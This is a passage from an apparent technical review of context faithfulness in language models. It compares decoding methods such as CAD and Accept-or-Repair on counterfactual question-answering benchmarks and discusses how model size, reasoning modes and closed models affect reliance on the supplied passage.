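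A gain on one counterfactual dataset may not carry over to another, even for the same model. CAD raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.5 points on NQ-Swap but lowered it by 0.1 points on ConFiQA. For Mistral-7B, it added 9.8 points on NQ-Swap and 11.4 on ConFiQA.

### Models that played no part in choosing the settings

In *Accept or Repair*, Lee and colleagues applied the settings chosen on the six main models to other models, including two from new families. The table gives the average of the counterfactual and ordinary scores.

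| Method | OLMo-2-13B | Yi-1.5-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 68.6 | 67.9 | 68.9 |
| CAD | 60.1 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Instructive Decoding | 64.3 | 56.1 | 66.4 |
| Strict prompt | 70.7 | 67.3 | 73.4 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 75.0 | 75.3 | 78.2 |

CAD lowered OLMo-2-13B's score by 8.5 points and Instructive Decoding lowered Yi-1.5-9B's by 11.8, even though both methods had looked useful on the six-model average. Telling the model to use only the passage did better than either method on all three models, but slightly worse than sampling on Yi.

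Part of the loss came from settings that were too strong. When Lee and colleagues retuned the settings for greedy decoding, using OLMo, Yi, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the best strength for CAD fell from 1 to 0.5. CAD then trailed plain greedy decoding by 1.7 points on OLMo and 3.4 on Yi. The new settings removed most of the loss on OLMo but hardly any on Yi. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding may also have affected the results.

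Accept-or-Repair improved on sampling for every model in the paper. It corrects only answers that don't occur in the passage, so a correction that works poorly for a model can damage fewer answers. When the researchers tuned the other methods separately for OLMo, Yi and Qwen3-32B, the best of them still trailed Accept-or-Repair by 3.5 to 5.6 points, so poor tuning doesn't fully explain its lead. However, these averages include FaithEval, which favours Accept-or-Repair's word matching.

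### Do larger models ignore the passage more?

Many papers repeat the claim that larger models rely more on memorised answers when the context conflicts with them. An early source is a 2021 experiment in which Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters on Natural Questions. For questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. For questions with new answers, the ratio rose only for the largest models.

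But these models had trained on the same answers that the edited passages later contradicted, and a larger model can memorise more of them. They had also trained on search results, which didn't always contain the answer. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on lower-ranked results, which contained the answer less often, the memorisation ratio went up. It went down when they trained on the correct passages. The ratio may therefore rise with size partly because larger models are better at learning to answer without the passage when their training rewards that.

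The 2024 results on model size are mixed. With regular decoding, LLaMA2-13B scored 6.19 points lower than LLaMA2-7B on Counterfacts but 1.84 points higher on ordinary Natural Questions passages. FLAN-T5-11B scored 2.77 points lower than FLAN-T5-3B on Counterfacts, though its F1 was only 0.91 points lower. OPT-13B did slightly better than OPT-6.7B.

Qwen3 offers a longer series, with five sizes of one family. The table shows scores with regular sampling from *Two Views, Two Strengths*.

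| Dataset | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 62.6 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 65.8 |
| NQ-Original | 73.3 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 83.7 |
| Difference | 10.7 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 17.9 |
| FaithEval | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| ConFiQA | 72.0 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 69.5 | – |

The NQ-Swap scores don't fall with size, and the two largest models do better than the two smallest. The FaithEval score drops by 4.5 points between 4B and 32B, but the 1.7B and 32B models are level. These results don't show anything like the steep rise in memorisation that Longpre and colleagues saw in T5.

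The gap between NQ-Swap and NQ-Original grows with model size, from 10.7 to 17.9 points. Larger models might be ignoring more of the edited passages, which would offset their better reading. But they have probably also memorized more of the original answers, which raises their NQ-Original scores when they miss something in the passage. Comparing each reply with the model's closed-book answer would help separate the two explanations.

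Scores differ more between model families than between sizes. On NQ-Swap, Qwen3-8B scored 67.7, Llama-3.1-8B 46.4 and Mistral-7B 36.4. Llama beat Qwen3-8B on SQuAD by 89.1 to 86.7, so poor reading comprehension doesn't explain its low NQ-Swap score. Llama also scored higher on FaithEval, 72.3 to 61.5, so neither family is consistently more faithful to the context.

Model size has a clearer effect on the correction methods. CAD lowered Qwen3-32B's score on ordinary passages by 5.6 points, more than twice the drop for any smaller Qwen3 model. On HotpotQA alone, the drop was 9.4 points. This fits the earlier finding that CAD does the most harm to answers the model already knows. A CAD strength chosen on small models may therefore be too high for a large one.

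### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so its reasoning is another source that can conflict with the passage. Li and colleagues gave models old reasoning along with a passage that contradicted it, and compared two ways of supplying that reasoning. In one, the model continued from the reasoning as though it had just finished thinking. In the other, they turned off the model's thinking mode and sent a new request containing the question, the reasoning and then the new passage. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the new passage.

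| Model | HotpotQA, continued | HotpotQA, new request | MuSiQue, continued | MuSiQue, new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | 78.0 | 11.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | 74.2 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 60.1 | 10.7 | 40.7 |

For all three models, how the reasoning was supplied mattered far more than which model was used. In two of them, input order explained most of the gap, because the new request put the passage last. Letting a model reason again corrected most of the conflicts, but telling it to verify the old reasoning did not.

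Larger models followed the passage more often. On the questions shared by four Qwen3 sizes, the 4B model followed the passage when continuing in 8.7% of HotpotQA conflicts, and the 32B model did so in 21.4%. On MuSiQue, the rate rose from 4.3% to 18.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, followed the passage in 58.4% of HotpotQA conflicts when it received a new request.

These rates suggest that once a reasoning model has written down an answer from memory, the passage may be unlikely to change it, though they don't directly measure reliance on parametric knowledge.

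The results for CAD and its variants may not apply to reasoning models, since both papers by Lee and colleagues switched off Qwen3's thinking mode. CAD also has a problem with long reasoning, because it adds everything the model has written to both of its prompts, including the one without the passage. If the reasoning has already quoted "Taiwan" from the passage, both prompts will make "Taiwan" likely, and CAD will have little difference to amplify.

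### Closed models

When Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2024, it exactly matched the swapped answer on 64.66% of Counterfacts items, and GPT-3.5 did so on 61.69%. FLAN-T5-3B, a far smaller model, scored 74.56%. Both GPT models are now obsolete, but the comparison shows that a model with greater general ability can follow its context less faithfully.

More recent commercial models make few errors on simple items. Three of them already followed Jeripity Venkata's contradicting sentences so often that no method could add more than 2.4 points. Models still make errors on harder material. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* tested 14 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Grok-4.3, on questions that combine altered facts from a table, a text and a set of database facts. The models' chains of reasoning were often inaccurate, and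 their performance changed when the three sources came in a different order. The inputs averaged about 8,300 tokens, so some of these errors may come from misreading the input rather than from relying on memory.

All the contrastive decoding methods need token probabilities, so they can't be used with a service that returns only text. A service that returns probabilities for only the top few tokens allows at best an approximation.

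Prompts can be used with any model, and so can the first half of Accept-or-Repair, which only checks whether the answer's words occur in the passage. For the second half, Lee and colleagues tried replacing the contrastive corrections with a new answer to the strict prompt. On the six main models, this version scored 4.2 points higher than sampling on NQ-Swap. Using the strict prompt on every question gained 3.4 points, and the full method gained 8.3. On ordinary passages, this version gained about one point, while the strict prompt alone gained nothing.

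When the model was told that its answer didn't occur in the passage and was asked again, it repeated 45% of the rejected answers, and its NQ-Swap score rose by only 1.6 points. All these figures come from open models, so a developer who uses a closed one would need to test the same prompts on it.
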